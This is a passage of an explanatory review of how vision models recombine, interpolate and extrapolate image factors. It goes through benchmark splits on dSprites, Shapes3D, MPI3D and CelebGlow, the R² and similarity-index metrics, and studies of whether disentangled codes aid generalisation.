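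All three came close to the best possible accuracy on single corruptions. With two corruptions, ordinary and contrastive training still did far better than chance, and with three they did fairly well, so the networks could handle combinations to some degree. With five or six, they rarely beat chance. Much of this decline is unavoidable because the images become hard for anyone to recognise. But rotation and colour inversion can both be undone exactly, so an image with both has lost no information. Even on such pairs, neither ordinary nor contrastive training reached the best possible accuracy.

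Contrastive training gained little over ordinary training. The modular network had the highest average in every comparison except faces with two corruptions, where contrastive training was marginally ahead.

Why did invariance help so little? Let f stand for the network's internal code, b for blur and i for colour inversion. Contrastive training teaches the network that

f(b(x)) = f(x) and f(i(x)) = f(x)

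for clean images x. For an image that is first inverted and then blurred, it would also need f(b(i(x))) = f(i(x)). But i(x) is an inverted image, and the network has only learned to ignore blur on images that are otherwise clean. Measurements inside the networks fit this account. Mason and colleagues scored how similarly each unit in the last layer before the output responded to the different single corruptions. For the handwritten characters, this score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations, and the other datasets mostly agreed. Accuracy did rise when units responded to a combination as they did to one of its parts, but invariance to the single corruptions did not reliably bring this about.

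The modular network has an important advantage in this comparison because it is given a list of the corruptions in each image, so that the right modules can run. The other two networks receive only the image. Part of the modular network's lead may come from this information rather than from its structure, and in practice, such as with a camera in the rain, the list would not be available. Its results also varied considerably with the random seed, mainly because the seed affected where in the network the modules ended up. With a second seed, it did better on objects with five corruptions and much worse on faces.

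Another version also kept a separate part for each corruption but repaired the image itself instead of the internal code. It did poorly with two or three corruptions, partly because the result depended on the order of the repairs. With more than three, it often did better than all three other methods.

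## How does a benchmark test recombination, interpolation and extrapolation, and how did models score?

Researchers test recombination, interpolation and extrapolation by controlling which images a model sees in training, rather than by altering the test images as a corruption benchmark does. Schott and colleagues did this with dSprites, Shapes3D, the photographs of MPI3D and their own dataset of faces, CelebGlow. They split each dataset into training and test images in four ways and had models predict the factors of every test image.

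### Four ways to divide a grid

Take two factors, size and horizontal position. Draw the sizes along the bottom of a sheet of paper, from small to large, and the positions up its side, from far left to far right. A dot marks each combination. The four splits divide the dots as follows:

- Random: the training and test dots lie scattered over the whole sheet.
- Composition, the group's name for recombination: the training dots form an L, with one strip up the left edge and another along the bottom. The test dots fill the remaining rectangle.
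- Interpolation: the training set lacks whole columns and rows at regular intervals. The training dots form a coarser grid, and the test dots lie in the gaps.
- Extrapolation: the training dots fill a rectangle at the bottom left, up to a certain size and a certain position. The test dots are all those above it or to its right.

In the composition split, the bottom strip contains every size and the left strip every position, so each test image combines values that appear in the training set, but not together. In the interpolation and extrapolation splits, every test image has at least one value that is absent from the training set.

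The random split is the baseline. The composition split is harder because the missing combinations form one large block, so most images in it have no close neighbour in the training set. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses the composition split to test a pair of networks, one of which describes a picture in a short message while the other redraws it.

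Every split uses about 30% of the images for training, so a low score on a systematic split can't be due to a smaller training set. This fixed share also determines how much of each factor's range can be held out. Suppose an extrapolation split involves two factors with 40 values each. If training includes the first 22 values of both, it covers (22/40)² = 30% of the images. Of the test images, 71% then have one unfamiliar value and 29% have two. With five factors, training would have to cover about 79% of each range, since 0.79⁵ is about 0.3. Less of each range would be held out, but 42% of the test images would have two or more unfamiliar values. An extrapolation score therefore combines results on images with one unfamiliar value and images with several.

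### The composition split of MPI3D

In MPI3D, the object's position depends on the two joints of the robot arm, each with 40 settings, numbered 0 to 39. Schott and colleagues call them the x and y positions. For the composition split, they reserved for training every image in which at least one joint is in settings 0 to 5. In the test images, both joints are in settings 6 to 39:

test share = (34/40)² = 0.7225, or about 72%.

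That is 749,088 of the 1,036,800 images, which leaves 287,712 for training. This agrees with the group's description of about 30% training and 70% test images. The two column headings are swapped in the table of split sizes in the paper's appendix, so the table wrongly lists the larger part as the training set.

This split tests only new pairings of joint settings. It does not depend on colour, shape, size, camera height or background, so each colour appears with each shape in training. Some test images are easy in this respect, because they are close to the training images. An image with both joints at setting 6 is one step away from a training image. An image with both at 39 is 34 steps away from the nearest one.

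The two joints do not act on the picture separately, as colour and shape do. According to *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, one joint turns the arm about a vertical axis at its base and the other about a horizontal axis. For a simplified arm of length L, turned by an angle α at the base and raised by an angle β, the sideways position of the tip as seen from the front is

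L · cos β · sin α.

The same turn at the base moves the arm's tip far across the picture when the arm is level, but hardly at all when it points almost straight up. A model that has seen the full turn at only a few raised positions has to work out how the turn moves the tip at the others. Failure on this split is therefore weak evidence that a network could not combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape.

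### The R² score

The models answer with numbers, such as 17 for the setting of a joint. For each factor j, Schott and colleagues calculate

R²_j = 1 − MSE_j / σ_j².

MSE_j is the mean squared error, the average of (true value − predicted value)² over the test images. σ_j² is the variance of the factor in the whole dataset. A score of 1 means no errors, a score of 0 means the mean squared error equals the variance, and a negative score means it exceeds the variance.

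Negative scores occur easily in extrapolation because the variance comes from all the images and the errors only from the test images. The sizes in dSprites can be numbered 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5 and a variance of 2.92. Suppose a model trained on sizes 0 to 3 then receives only shapes of sizes 4 and 5, in equal numbers:

| Model's answer | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| the correct size | 0 | 1 |
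| always 3, the largest size in training | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| always 2.5, the average of the dataset | 4.25 | −0.46 |
| always 1.5, the average of the training sizes | 9.25 | −2.17 |

A model can therefore score above 0 without identifying any shape as larger than those in its training data. Schott and colleagues plot negative scores as 0, so their plots do not show how far below 0 a model scored.

### Seventeen approaches

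Schott (2021), in *Selected Inductive Biases in Neural Networks To Generalize Beyond the Training Domain*, a doctoral thesis that includes the benchmark, argues that inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network's design and training, are needed to single out the right model among the many that fit the training images. The group chose 17 approaches that represent three kinds of bias:

| Group | Approaches |
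|---|---|
| Unsupervised or weakly supervised (4) | β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE, PCL |
| Fully supervised (10) | MLP, CNN, CoordConv, coordinate-based network, rotation-equivariant network, larger rotation-equivariant network, spatial transformer, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet |
| Pretrained on ImageNet (3) | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet |

The approaches with little or no supervision are designed to learn a disentangled code. β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its codes, learns from single images. Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL learn from pairs of related images. SlowVAE, for example, uses the fact that only a few factors change noticeably from one video frame to the next. These pairs contain information that single unlabelled images lack, and under certain assumptions they let a method identify the true factors, up to ambiguities such as their order. Schott notes that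 these guarantees cover only the training set.

The fully supervised networks differ in what their designs assume about images. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer and assumes nothing about how pixels are arranged. A CNN is a convolutional neural network, and CoordConv also gives a CNN's filters their position in the image. The rotation-equivariant networks handle rotations in the image plane the way convolution handles shifts, and the spatial transformer can rotate, shift or rescale an image before processing it. ResNet and DenseNet are much deeper CNNs.

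Pretrained networks train on ImageNet first, then continue training on the benchmark's images. The two ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs, and the DenseNet on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

The 17 approaches, four datasets and four splits make 272 combinations. The group trained each combination with several random seeds, and trained more than 2,000 models in total, including those for further experiments. An unlucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern.

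### Scores on MPI3D

On the random split of the MPI3D photographs, ResNet-50 made practically no errors. On the three systematic splits, its average score over the factors fell below 0.3:

| Split | Average R² | Squared error as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0% |
| Composition | 0.26 | 74% |
| Interpolation | 0.29 | 71% |
| Extrapolation | 0.22 | 78% |

A score of 0.22 on a single joint would mean a typical error of about ten settings, a quarter of the joint's range. The perfect score on the random split shows that the pictures contain enough information to determine every factor, that the network is large enough to extract it, and that 30% of the images are enough to learn from if they come from all over the grid.

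ResNet-50 did hardly better on interpolation than on extrapolation. This is perhaps the most surprising score, because the missing values lay at regular intervals between values seen in training, and one might expect a network to fill such gaps almost automatically.

The average doesn't show which factors the network got wrong. With seven factors, a network could score 0.22 by predicting all of them poorly, or by predicting five perfectly and scoring about −1.7 on each of the other two. When Schott and colleagues scored the factors separately, they found most of the error in the unfamiliar ones.

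The other approaches also dropped sharply on the systematic splits of MPI3D. Schott reports that, across all the datasets, no model scored high on every systematic split, regardless of architecture or amount of supervision. Pretraining on millions of photographs did not solve the problem either. Scores were generally lowest for extrapolation.

### Were real photographs to blame?

Schott and colleagues report that generalisation dropped significantly from artificial datasets to more realistic ones. Imperfections in real photographs, such as reflections, uneven light and camera noise, might explain the drop. The simulated versions of MPI3D make it possible to test this explanation.

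The group repeated the test on the deliberately crude renderings, and the models again failed on the systematic splits, so real photographs did not cause the drop. MPI3D also differs from the easier datasets in ways that remain in the renderings: an arm swings the object through space, the object's outline changes with the angle, and three cameras record it from different heights. The comparison between datasets supports the claim that this scene is harder, but it doesn't show that realism is the reason.

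### Partial success on Shapes3D

On Shapes3D, most models did well on composition and interpolation. Schott suggests this is because most of the factors are colours and the parts of the scene stay in the same place. A network can get the wall colour from the same few background pixels in every image. In MPI3D, it has to find the object before it can tell the object's colour.

The other reason is that linear interpolation may suit colour better than position. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the networks are made up of linear pieces. A change of colour alters the three colour values of the same pixels, often gradually, so a network that draws a straight line between two familiar colours may be right about the colour in between. But when an object moves, some pixels go dark and others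 light up, and the picture for the middle position is not the average of the pictures on either side.

This account fits the results but is still a hypothesis. One could test it by letting the object in Shapes3D move around the room while keeping the colours the same, or by replacing ReLU with another function.

Extrapolation was harder on Shapes3D too. Part of the difficulty may come from how the colours are numbered, which follows the colour wheel from red through green and blue and back towards red. A network that has never seen the last colours has to give them the highest numbers, although they look more like red, which has the lowest. Size does not have this problem, because larger objects do belong at the far end of the scale.

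### Faces with adjustable age and smile

Schott and colleagues made CelebGlow to include factors closer to those in everyday photographs. They used Glow, a network trained on celebrity photographs, to turn lists of numbers into faces. Moving in one direction through the space of these lists makes the face smile more, another direction makes it older, and a third makes its hair blonder.

The group drew random starting points and rendered every combination of steps along these three directions. They kept the starting points close together so that the faces did not already differ too much in age, smile or hair colour. The factor values count steps inside Glow, so the highest age level, six, is however old Glow makes a face look after that many steps, and need not correspond to any particular number of years.

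Even on the random split, the smaller models did worse on CelebGlow than on the other datasets. Schott attributes this to its 1,000 categories, presumably the different starting faces, which may require a network at least as large as ResNet-50. A small network's low score on a systematic split of CelebGlow is therefore informative only when compared with its score on the random split. Relative to the random split, composition and interpolation lowered scores slightly, and extrapolation lowered them substantially.

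The CelebGlow results also suggest that everyday factors are not always harder than geometric ones. The models recombined the properties of CelebGlow's faces much better than those of MPI3D's objects, even though the faces look more natural. One possible reason is that Glow's images change smoothly along each direction and the face stays in the middle of the picture, as the object does in Shapes3D. The experiment does not establish this, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

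### Toy worlds and numerical answers

The pictures in these tests are small, and each shows one object or one face under controlled conditions. The original MPI3D photographs measure 512 by 512 pixels, but experiments usually shrink them to 64 by 64, the size used in dSprites and Shapes3D. A low score shows that a network did not learn how the factors work even in these simple scenes, but doing well on them would not show that it could learn this in a street scene with dozens of objects.

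The method also requires known factors. Schott calls more realistic scenes a natural extension but notes that they would require a large dataset labelled for several factors.

The benchmark uses regression, so a model answers with a number on a continuous scale. This suits position and size, because a small error deserves a better score than a large one. It suits shape less well. If the numbers 0, 1 and 2 stand for square, ellipse and heart, a model that can't tell a square from a heart minimises its expected squared error by answering 1, which means ellipse. R² scores also can't be converted into percentages of correct answers. A model that is always three settings off for a joint of the MPI3D arm has an R² of 0.93, although it never gives the right setting.

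Schott raises the more basic question of whether a model should generalise along every factor. An enlarged elephant shows hairs and folds of skin that were invisible in the small picture, so knowing how size works in general is not enough. In dSprites, by contrast, a large heart is just a magnified small one. Some combinations of factors are also undesirable, such as a car facing the wrong way on a one-way street. Schott replies that people can imagine such a car and still know that it should not be there. A model used in traffic would also have to recognise the car, since drivers sometimes make this mistake.

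The scores reflect the state of the art in 2021. The networks were small by later standards, and none had learned from images paired with text. When Camposampiero and colleagues tested newer networks in 2025, they got similar results on dSprites and Shapes3D but significantly better ones on the MPI3D photographs. They could not identify the cause of the improvement, because they had also replaced regression with classification and prepared the images differently.

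## Why do benchmarks disagree about whether models can recombine what they know?

Benchmarks disagree about recombination largely because "unseen combination" covers tests of very different difficulty. One test leaves a tiny corner of the grid of possible combinations out of training, while another removes every image that combines two particular values. Researchers also disagree about which tests are hard. Schott and colleagues describe an earlier study as covering only a weak form of composition, and Camposampiero and colleagues say that splits like the one Schott's group used rest on a shallower definition of composition.

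### A missing cell or a missing pairing

The earlier study, *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), separates two kinds of recombination.

In recombination-to-element, the training set lacks one combination of all the factors. The group divided the range of each dSprites factor into three parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cells, and removed the cell containing small ellipses in the bottom right corner, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees. If the cells are about equal in size, that is 0.4% of the images.

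In recombination-to-range, the training set lacks every image with a given pair of values, whatever the other factors are. For this test, the group removed every image with a square in the right half, which was a sixth of the dataset, or 122,880 images. The models still saw squares of every size and rotation on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right.

A model can pass the first test without recombining anything. For each missing ellipse, the training set contains a slightly larger ellipse in the same place and at the same angle. For a missing square at the right-hand edge, the closest training images show either a different shape in that place or a square at least 16 positions further left. Montero and colleagues' models could redraw the missing ellipses but not the missing squares, and the group concluded that the models were relying on overall similarity to the training images.

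### The similarity index

Camposampiero and colleagues express this kind of difference as a number. Take a test image and find the training image that has the most factor values in common with it. The similarity index c is the smallest number of shared values that the split allows for any test image. With I factors, there are three regimes:

- c = I: every combination occurs in training, so this is the ordinary test in distribution.
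- c from 1 to I − 1: every value occurs in training, but some combinations do not.
- c = 0: some values never occur in training. The group calls this extrapolation, although a factor such as shape has no range to go beyond.

Their procedure for splitting a dataset works as follows:

1. Choose c, and set a threshold for each factor. Values at or above the threshold count as high.
2. List every possible set of c + 1 factors.
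3. For each set, remove from the training data all images in which every factor in the set is high.
4. Use the removed images as the test set.

Suppose there are three factors with ten values each, and the upper five values of each are high. The 1,000 combinations then divide like this:

| c | The split withholds a combination if | Withheld | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all three values are high | 125 | 875 |
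| 1 | at least two values are high | 500 | 500 |
| 0 | any value is high | 875 | 125 |

The procedure guarantees the chosen c because no training image has more than c high values, so a test image whose values are all high can share at most c of them with any training image. A test image with only h high values can share all its low values and c of its high ones, which gives it I − h + c values in common with its nearest training image. At c = 1, 375 of the 500 test combinations have exactly two high values and share two values with their nearest training image, while the other 125 share only one. The index describes the hardest test images in a split, and most of the others may be easier.

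A model that has not separated every factor can still succeed at c = 2, but may fail at c = 1. Suppose a network has learned each combination of shape and size, such as "large cube", as a single unit, and has learned colour separately. At c = 2, it can still recognise a large blue cube if training included large cubes in other colours and other blue objects. At c = 1, the training set may contain no large cubes, so the network has no unit for them. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore regard c = 1 as a test of whether a model has separated the factors. It is what Montero's group calls recombination-to-range, applied to every pair of factors at once.

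In the worked example, the training set shrinks from 875 combinations to 125 as c falls, so lower scores could reflect the smaller amount of data. To prevent this, Camposampiero and colleagues changed the thresholds with c, aiming to withhold about 40% of the images each time. In the example, counting the top seven values as high for c = 2 would withhold 343 combinations, and counting the top four as high for c = 1 would withhold 352.

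### Scores on six datasets

The group ran this test on dSprites, Shapes3D, the MPI3D photographs, I-RAVEN, Cars3D and CLEVR. I-RAVEN has flat shapes from a visual reasoning test, Cars3D has low-resolution renderings of 183 types of car, and CLEVR has rendered solids that also differ in material. The models were classifiers, which choose one of a fixed list of values for each factor. An answer counted as correct only if every factor was right.

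ResNet-50, the convolutional network that scored so low on MPI3D in 2021, is typical. The table shows its accuracy in percent when trained from scratch. The last column gives its accuracy, in the runs at c = 1, on held-out images of combinations that occur in training.

| Dataset (factors) | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | In distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (4) | 0 | 25 | 88 | 85 | | | 100 |
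| I-RAVEN (3) | 0 | 28 | 41 | | | | 100 |
| Cars3D (3) | 0 | 39 | 51 | | | | 92 |
| Shapes3D (5) | 0 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 | | 100 |
| MPI3D (6) | 0 | 45 | 52 | 95 | 56 | 95 | 100 |
| CLEVR (4) | 0 | 34 | 56 | 81 | | | 100 |

Scores generally rise with c, and on dSprites and Shapes3D, nearly all of the improvement beyond c = 1 comes by c = 2. Testing only c = 3 on Shapes3D would therefore suggest that ResNet-50 recombines perfectly, while testing only c = 1 on dSprites would suggest that it mostly can't.

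No ordinary architecture was best on every dataset. At c = 1 on MPI3D, DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, scored 58% and the newer ConvNeXt-Small 38%. On I-RAVEN, DenseNet-161 scored 7% and ConvNeXt-Small 45%. A ranking of architectures from a single dataset is therefore an unreliable guide to how they will rank on others.

Longer training did not help. The group trained a ResNet-101 on selected pairs of factors for up to 240 times as many steps, to check whether the ability to recombine emerged late. On Cars3D, this meant 60,000 passes through the data instead of 250. The network kept its perfect score on the training images, but its accuracy on missing combinations either levelled off below 100% or collapsed.

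The zeros at c = 0 may occur even when the network detects that an object is larger than any in training. A classifier has a separate output for each value, and if no training image has a given value, training only pushes that output down, which leaves the network no practical way to give the right answer. The regression models of 2021 could at least have output a larger number.

The dip on MPI3D at c = 4 suggests that something besides c changed between columns. Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the differences in score entirely to similarity, on the grounds that the amount of training data was fixed. But some MPI3D factors have only three values, which leaves little room to adjust the thresholds. The listed thresholds withhold about 26% of the images at c = 3, 41% at c = 4 and 29% at c = 5, and ResNet-50 did much worse on the split that withheld the most. The effect of c is still credible,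 because on Shapes3D the share withheld stays near 40% from c = 1 to c = 4 and the score still jumps from 87% to 100%. On MPI3D, however, part of the pattern probably comes from how much data was withheld.

### Testing one pair at a time

An older test of recombination takes two factors at a time, withholds some of their combinations, and trains a model to predict just those two factors. This shows which pairs are hard to recombine, but each pair needs its own training run, so six factors require 15 runs. The split by thresholds needs only one run for all factors.

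Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 3,600 models on five of the datasets, one pair of factors at a time, and compared their scores with those at c = 1. Accuracy was on average 11.6 points lower when all factors were tested together. Roughly this drop is expected, because the joint test withheld 40% of the images instead of 10% and required models to get more factors right. A model that got each factor right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get both factors of a pair right in 90% of images but all six right in only 74%.

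The gap is an average, and it reverses on dSprites. The pair-by-pair test on that dataset covered only shape and size, and almost every ordinary network scored zero on the missing combinations. But one of them, DenseNet-121, scored 56% at c = 1 in the joint test. The joint test set also includes images missing from training for other reasons, such as an unseen pairing of two positions, and many of these are evidently easier.

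Shape and size were hard to recombine in every dataset that varied both, while object size and wall colour were easy to recombine in Shapes3D. The group suspects that shape and size are intrinsically hard to separate, perhaps because of how they interact. Both affect the object's outline, whereas wall colour affects different pixels. Two benchmarks with the same c and the same share of missing images can therefore give opposite results if they withhold different pairs.

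### Two results for the same photographs

The clearest conflict is in the results on MPI3D. On the composition split of Schott and colleagues, ResNet-50 had an average R² of 0.26. In the newer study by Camposampiero and colleagues, it identified all six factors correctly in 45% of the test images at c = 1 and in 95% at c = 5. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from using classification instead of regression, preparing the images differently, or using different models.

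The change to classification also changed the unit of measurement. Suppose a network finds the exact setting of an arm joint in 45% of images and guesses at random in the rest. Random guesses have a mean squared error of twice the variance, so its R² is

1 − 0.55 × 2 = −0.1.

The two studies' scores therefore can't be placed on one scale. The change to a classifier may also have improved the answers. When two distant settings get similar probabilities, a classifier has to pick one instead of giving a value in between, and it will sometimes be right.

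Newer models are unlikely to explain the disagreement. ResNet-50 is in both studies, and at c = 1 it did better on MPI3D than the more recent ConvNeXt and Swin networks, which scored between 35% and 39%. The effect of image preparation is harder to judge, because the 2025 group shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and blurred them slightly, but did not report how the same networks do without the blur.

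Details of the network can matter as much as any of this. In the pair-by-pair tests, the group replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with a version that lets the network learn how strongly to pass on negative numbers. Average accuracy on missing combinations rose by 13 points over four datasets, and by 5 points on MPI3D. The same change barely affected DenseNet-161 and slightly lowered the scores of the ConvNeXt networks, which normally use a function other than ReLU.

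The results may also differ because the studies split the data differently, an explanation the group does not list. The robot arm has 40 × 40 = 1,600 poses. The 2021 composition split withheld every image in which both joints were at setting 6 or above, leaving 444 poses in training. At c = 1, the 2025 study's thresholds exclude only the poses in which both joints are at setting 34 or above. The other 1,564 appear in training, though often with only some of the colours and shapes. At c = 5, all 1,600 appear. The newer networks also had nearly twice as many training images.

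The index counts how many values a test image shares with a training image, but ignores how far apart the remaining values are and how the factors interact in the picture. Camposampiero and colleagues class the 2021 study with the easier tests because every test image has a training image that differs only in one joint setting, and so shares six of seven values. Yet a network in the 2021 test had to recognise poses it had never seen, whereas at c = 5 it only had to recognise familiar poses with a different object or background. If what the index ignores is the main reason the two results differ, they do not conflict. Training the 2025 classifiers on the 2021 split would settle much of the question.

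The studies also differ on whether pretraining helps. On MPI3D, Schott and colleagues found that networks pretrained on photographs did somewhat better on average than networks trained from scratch. In the newer study, pretrained networks did worse. At c = 1, ResNet-101 scored 42% when trained from scratch and 28% after pretraining. The ResNets in the 2021 study had been pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs, which may or may not explain the difference.

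### Reading a reported success

A claim that a model handles new combinations means little without knowing which combinations were missing from training. Montero and colleagues give the example of SCAN, a 2018 model that draws pictures from descriptions. It could draw a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor, although that combination was not in its training data. The published account left unclear what else was missing. If training included the same room with a suitcase of another colour, SCAN only had to change one detail of a familiar picture. If training never paired blue walls with a magenta floor, the task was harder. By contrast, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) specifies that its models, which represent each object in a scene separately, succeeded at recombination-to-range in cases that were hard for earlier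 models. Which combinations were missing also matters for claims that larger scale brings recombination, such as the one in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt et al., 2025).

Readers should also check how much of the grid was missing. A model that generalises when 0.4% of the images are withheld may fail when 40% are, even if the missing images are of the same kind. Readers also need the number of values withheld for each factor, because a percentage alone doesn't show whether training lacked a few poses of the arm or most of them.

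The distance between test and training images is the hardest of these to determine from a paper. The index c gives part of it. For ordered factors, such as position, readers also need the number of steps to the nearest training value, and for any factor it helps to know whether some training image looks nearly the same. A simple baseline would give each test image the labels of the training image most similar to it, pixel by pixel. If this baseline scores well on the withheld factors, a network's success on the same split is poor evidence that it recombines what it knows.

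A score can change considerably depending on whether the model learned its task at all and how the researchers decided when to stop training. In a few of the 2025 runs, the network scored zero even on its training images, so its zero on the missing combinations is not evidence about recombination. Camposampiero and colleagues chose the version of each network that did best on familiar combinations. In their pair-by-pair tests, choosing the version that did best on the test images would have raised accuracy by about 9 points on average, nearly as much as the gap between their two ways of testing.

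## Does separating the factors inside a model make it recombine them?

Disentanglement seems like a natural remedy for failures on missing pairings. If a model keeps shape and position in separate parts of its code, it can represent a square on the right without having seen one, by combining the shape value it uses for other squares with the position value it uses for other objects on the right.

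Recombining factors takes two steps, and either can fail even if the other works. The encoder has to assign the right factor values to an unfamiliar image. The decoder or readout then has to handle a combination of values that it never received in training.

### How a β-VAE encourages separation

For each number in the code, the encoder of a β-VAE outputs a mean and a variance. The model draws a random value from that range, and the decoder redraws the image from the drawn values. Training maximises

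E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the image and z the code. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's output for this image, q(z | x), is from p(z), a fixed distribution in which all code numbers vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. For one code number with mean m and variance v, it equals

½ (m² + v − ln v − 1).

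A code number that ignores the image (m = 0, v = 1) has a penalty of 0, while one that gives a precise value, such as m = 1 with v = 0.01, has a penalty of 2.3. Training therefore favours using a code number only if it improves the reconstruction by more than β times the penalty. With β = 1, this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. Higher values of β penalise information more heavily and push the code numbers towards independence.

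If size and position vary independently in the images, a code with one number for each fits p(z) well. Some codes that mix the two fit equally well, as the proof by Locatello and colleagues implies, so the penalty encourages separation but can't guarantee it. The penalty also reduces detail. Montero and colleagues found that reconstructions generally got worse as β increased.

### How the DCI score measures separation

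The DCI score, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To calculate it, researchers train a simple model to predict each factor from the code and record how much each code number contributes to each prediction. For code number i, let P_ij be the share of its contributions that goes to factor j. With K factors, its disentanglement is

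D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij · log_K P_ij.

The disentanglement score for each number in the code is 1 if that number matters for predicting only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the numbers that contribute more to the predictions. Completeness scores each factor in the same way, with 1 meaning that only one number matters for predicting it and 0 meaning that all of them matter equally. Informativeness measures how accurately the code predicts the factors.

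A code with one number for size s and one for position p scores 1. The code s + p and s − p contains the same information but scores 0 if both factors have the same spread. A code number that gets 90% of its contributions from one factor and 10% from the other scores only 0.53. A low score therefore means that the code mixes the factors, though it may still contain all the information about them.

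### A decoder with perfect inputs

Montero and colleagues trained ordinary variational autoencoders, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, the last of which directly penalise dependence between the numbers in the code. The models' disentanglement scores varied widely, but every model passed the easy test and failed the harder ones. The easy test left a single combination of factor values out of training, while the harder ones left out every image with a particular pairing, such as squares on the right.

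Disentanglement did affect how the models failed. When the target was a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. On the easy test, the entangled models were often slightly better, because models with a strong penalty (β = 12) tended to turn small ellipses into circles.

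None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so imperfect separation might still have been the problem. To check this, the group removed the encoder and trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. The decoder still could not generate the missing pairings.

Redrawing an image might also put too little pressure on a network to learn how factors combine, so the group designed a task that requires it. The network receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. It learned to do this and developed a highly disentangled code even with β = 1. When a single cell was missing from the training data, its error (a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 37 in training and 14 in the test. When a pairing was missing, the error rose from 50 in training to 346 in the test.

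### An encoder that puts new combinations in the wrong place

A wrong picture can come from the encoder, the decoder or both. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the codes to find out which. It used the task with two images because that task separates the factors almost completely. The researchers again withheld squares on the right from dSprites. They also withheld pill-shaped objects in half of the colours from Shapes3D and cylinders in half of the vertical range from MPI3D.

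The encoder shifted the codes of withheld images towards those of combinations in the training set. A working encoder would have given a square on the right its usual value for squares and its usual value for that position. The images reconstructed from the shifted codes typically had the right position or colour but the wrong shape. On MPI3D the shift was smaller, although the codes of withheld images were more scattered than those of training images.

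The encoder might have learned badly because its decoder was also bad. To test this, the group trained encoders alone to predict the true factor values, and the same shift appeared. They also trained a complete model on all the images, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder on images without the held-out pairing. The encoder still failed, and this time the errors had to come from the encoder itself.

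The models easily handled new pairings of floor and wall colour in Shapes3D, and of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. Montero and colleagues argue that these factors affect different pixels, so a network can read each from its own part of the picture. Shape and position together determine the same pixels, and the network has to learn how. This agrees with the pair-by-pair tests of Camposampiero and colleagues, in which most networks had trouble recombining shape and size.

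Shared pixels can't be the whole explanation. Horizontal and vertical position also affect the same pixels, yet one of the models in the 2022 study correctly encoded circles in the middle of the picture after training only on circles elsewhere. It failed when the images contained triangles and squares and only the squares were missing from the middle. Shape may be especially hard, or a gap may be easy to fill when familiar examples of the same object surround it.

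### Encoder, decoder and readout

Schott and colleagues found a more favourable relationship. Among their models trained for disentanglement, those with higher DCI scores also tended to predict the factors better on test images, with a Pearson correlation of 0.63. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in disentanglement statistically account for about 40% of the variation in prediction scores.

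This correlation is weaker support for disentanglement than it seems, because the group calculated DCI from the codes of training and test images together. An encoder that misplaces unfamiliar combinations will probably get a lower DCI score, so the score partly measures the generalisation it is supposed to explain. The correlation also varied between datasets and splits. Overall, these models did worse on the systematic splits than supervised networks.

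The group then replaced the encoder with the true factor values, in a different order and with some signs reversed. A readout trained on these codes reached an R² of at least 0.99 on the test images. Together with the two studies by Montero's group, this makes it possible to test each part of a model separately:

| Part | What it received | Result outside the training support |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | true factor values | wrong pictures for missing pairings |
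| Encoder | images, with a good decoder held fixed | wrong codes for missing pairings |
| Readout | true factor values | R² of at least 0.99 |

The readout had by far the easiest task, since it only had to match each number to a factor and sometimes reverse its sign. The encoder and decoder had to capture how several factors together produce an image. A high DCI score on familiar images shows that the encoder separates the factors in those images, but not that it has learned how the factors combine well enough to encode a new combination correctly.

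### Correlated factors

In most real data, factors are correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects usually appeared at larger viewing angles.

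Correlations in the training data can lead a variational autoencoder to mix the correlated factors in its code. Its distribution p(z) treats the code numbers as independent. If one number encoded size and another encoded angle, the model would also generate large objects at small angles, which hardly ever occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, such a model can match the distribution of correlated data exactly only if its code is entangled.

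The experimental results were consistent with this. When size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, one number in the code typically followed the main trend, from small objects at small angles to large objects at large angles, and another recorded deviations from it. The group's entanglement score for this pair was 0.38 with the strongest correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was smaller on dSprites, where the correlated pair's score rose from 0.11 to 0.17.

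Yet one of the entangled models could redraw large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with almost no probability in its training data. The model's codes for the training images formed a slanted grid, and its codes for the new images extended that grid. The group found this by inspecting individual models, so it is unclear how common it is. Still, it shows that a model doesn't need to separate factors to recombine them, and the results from Montero's group show that separating them is not sufficient either.

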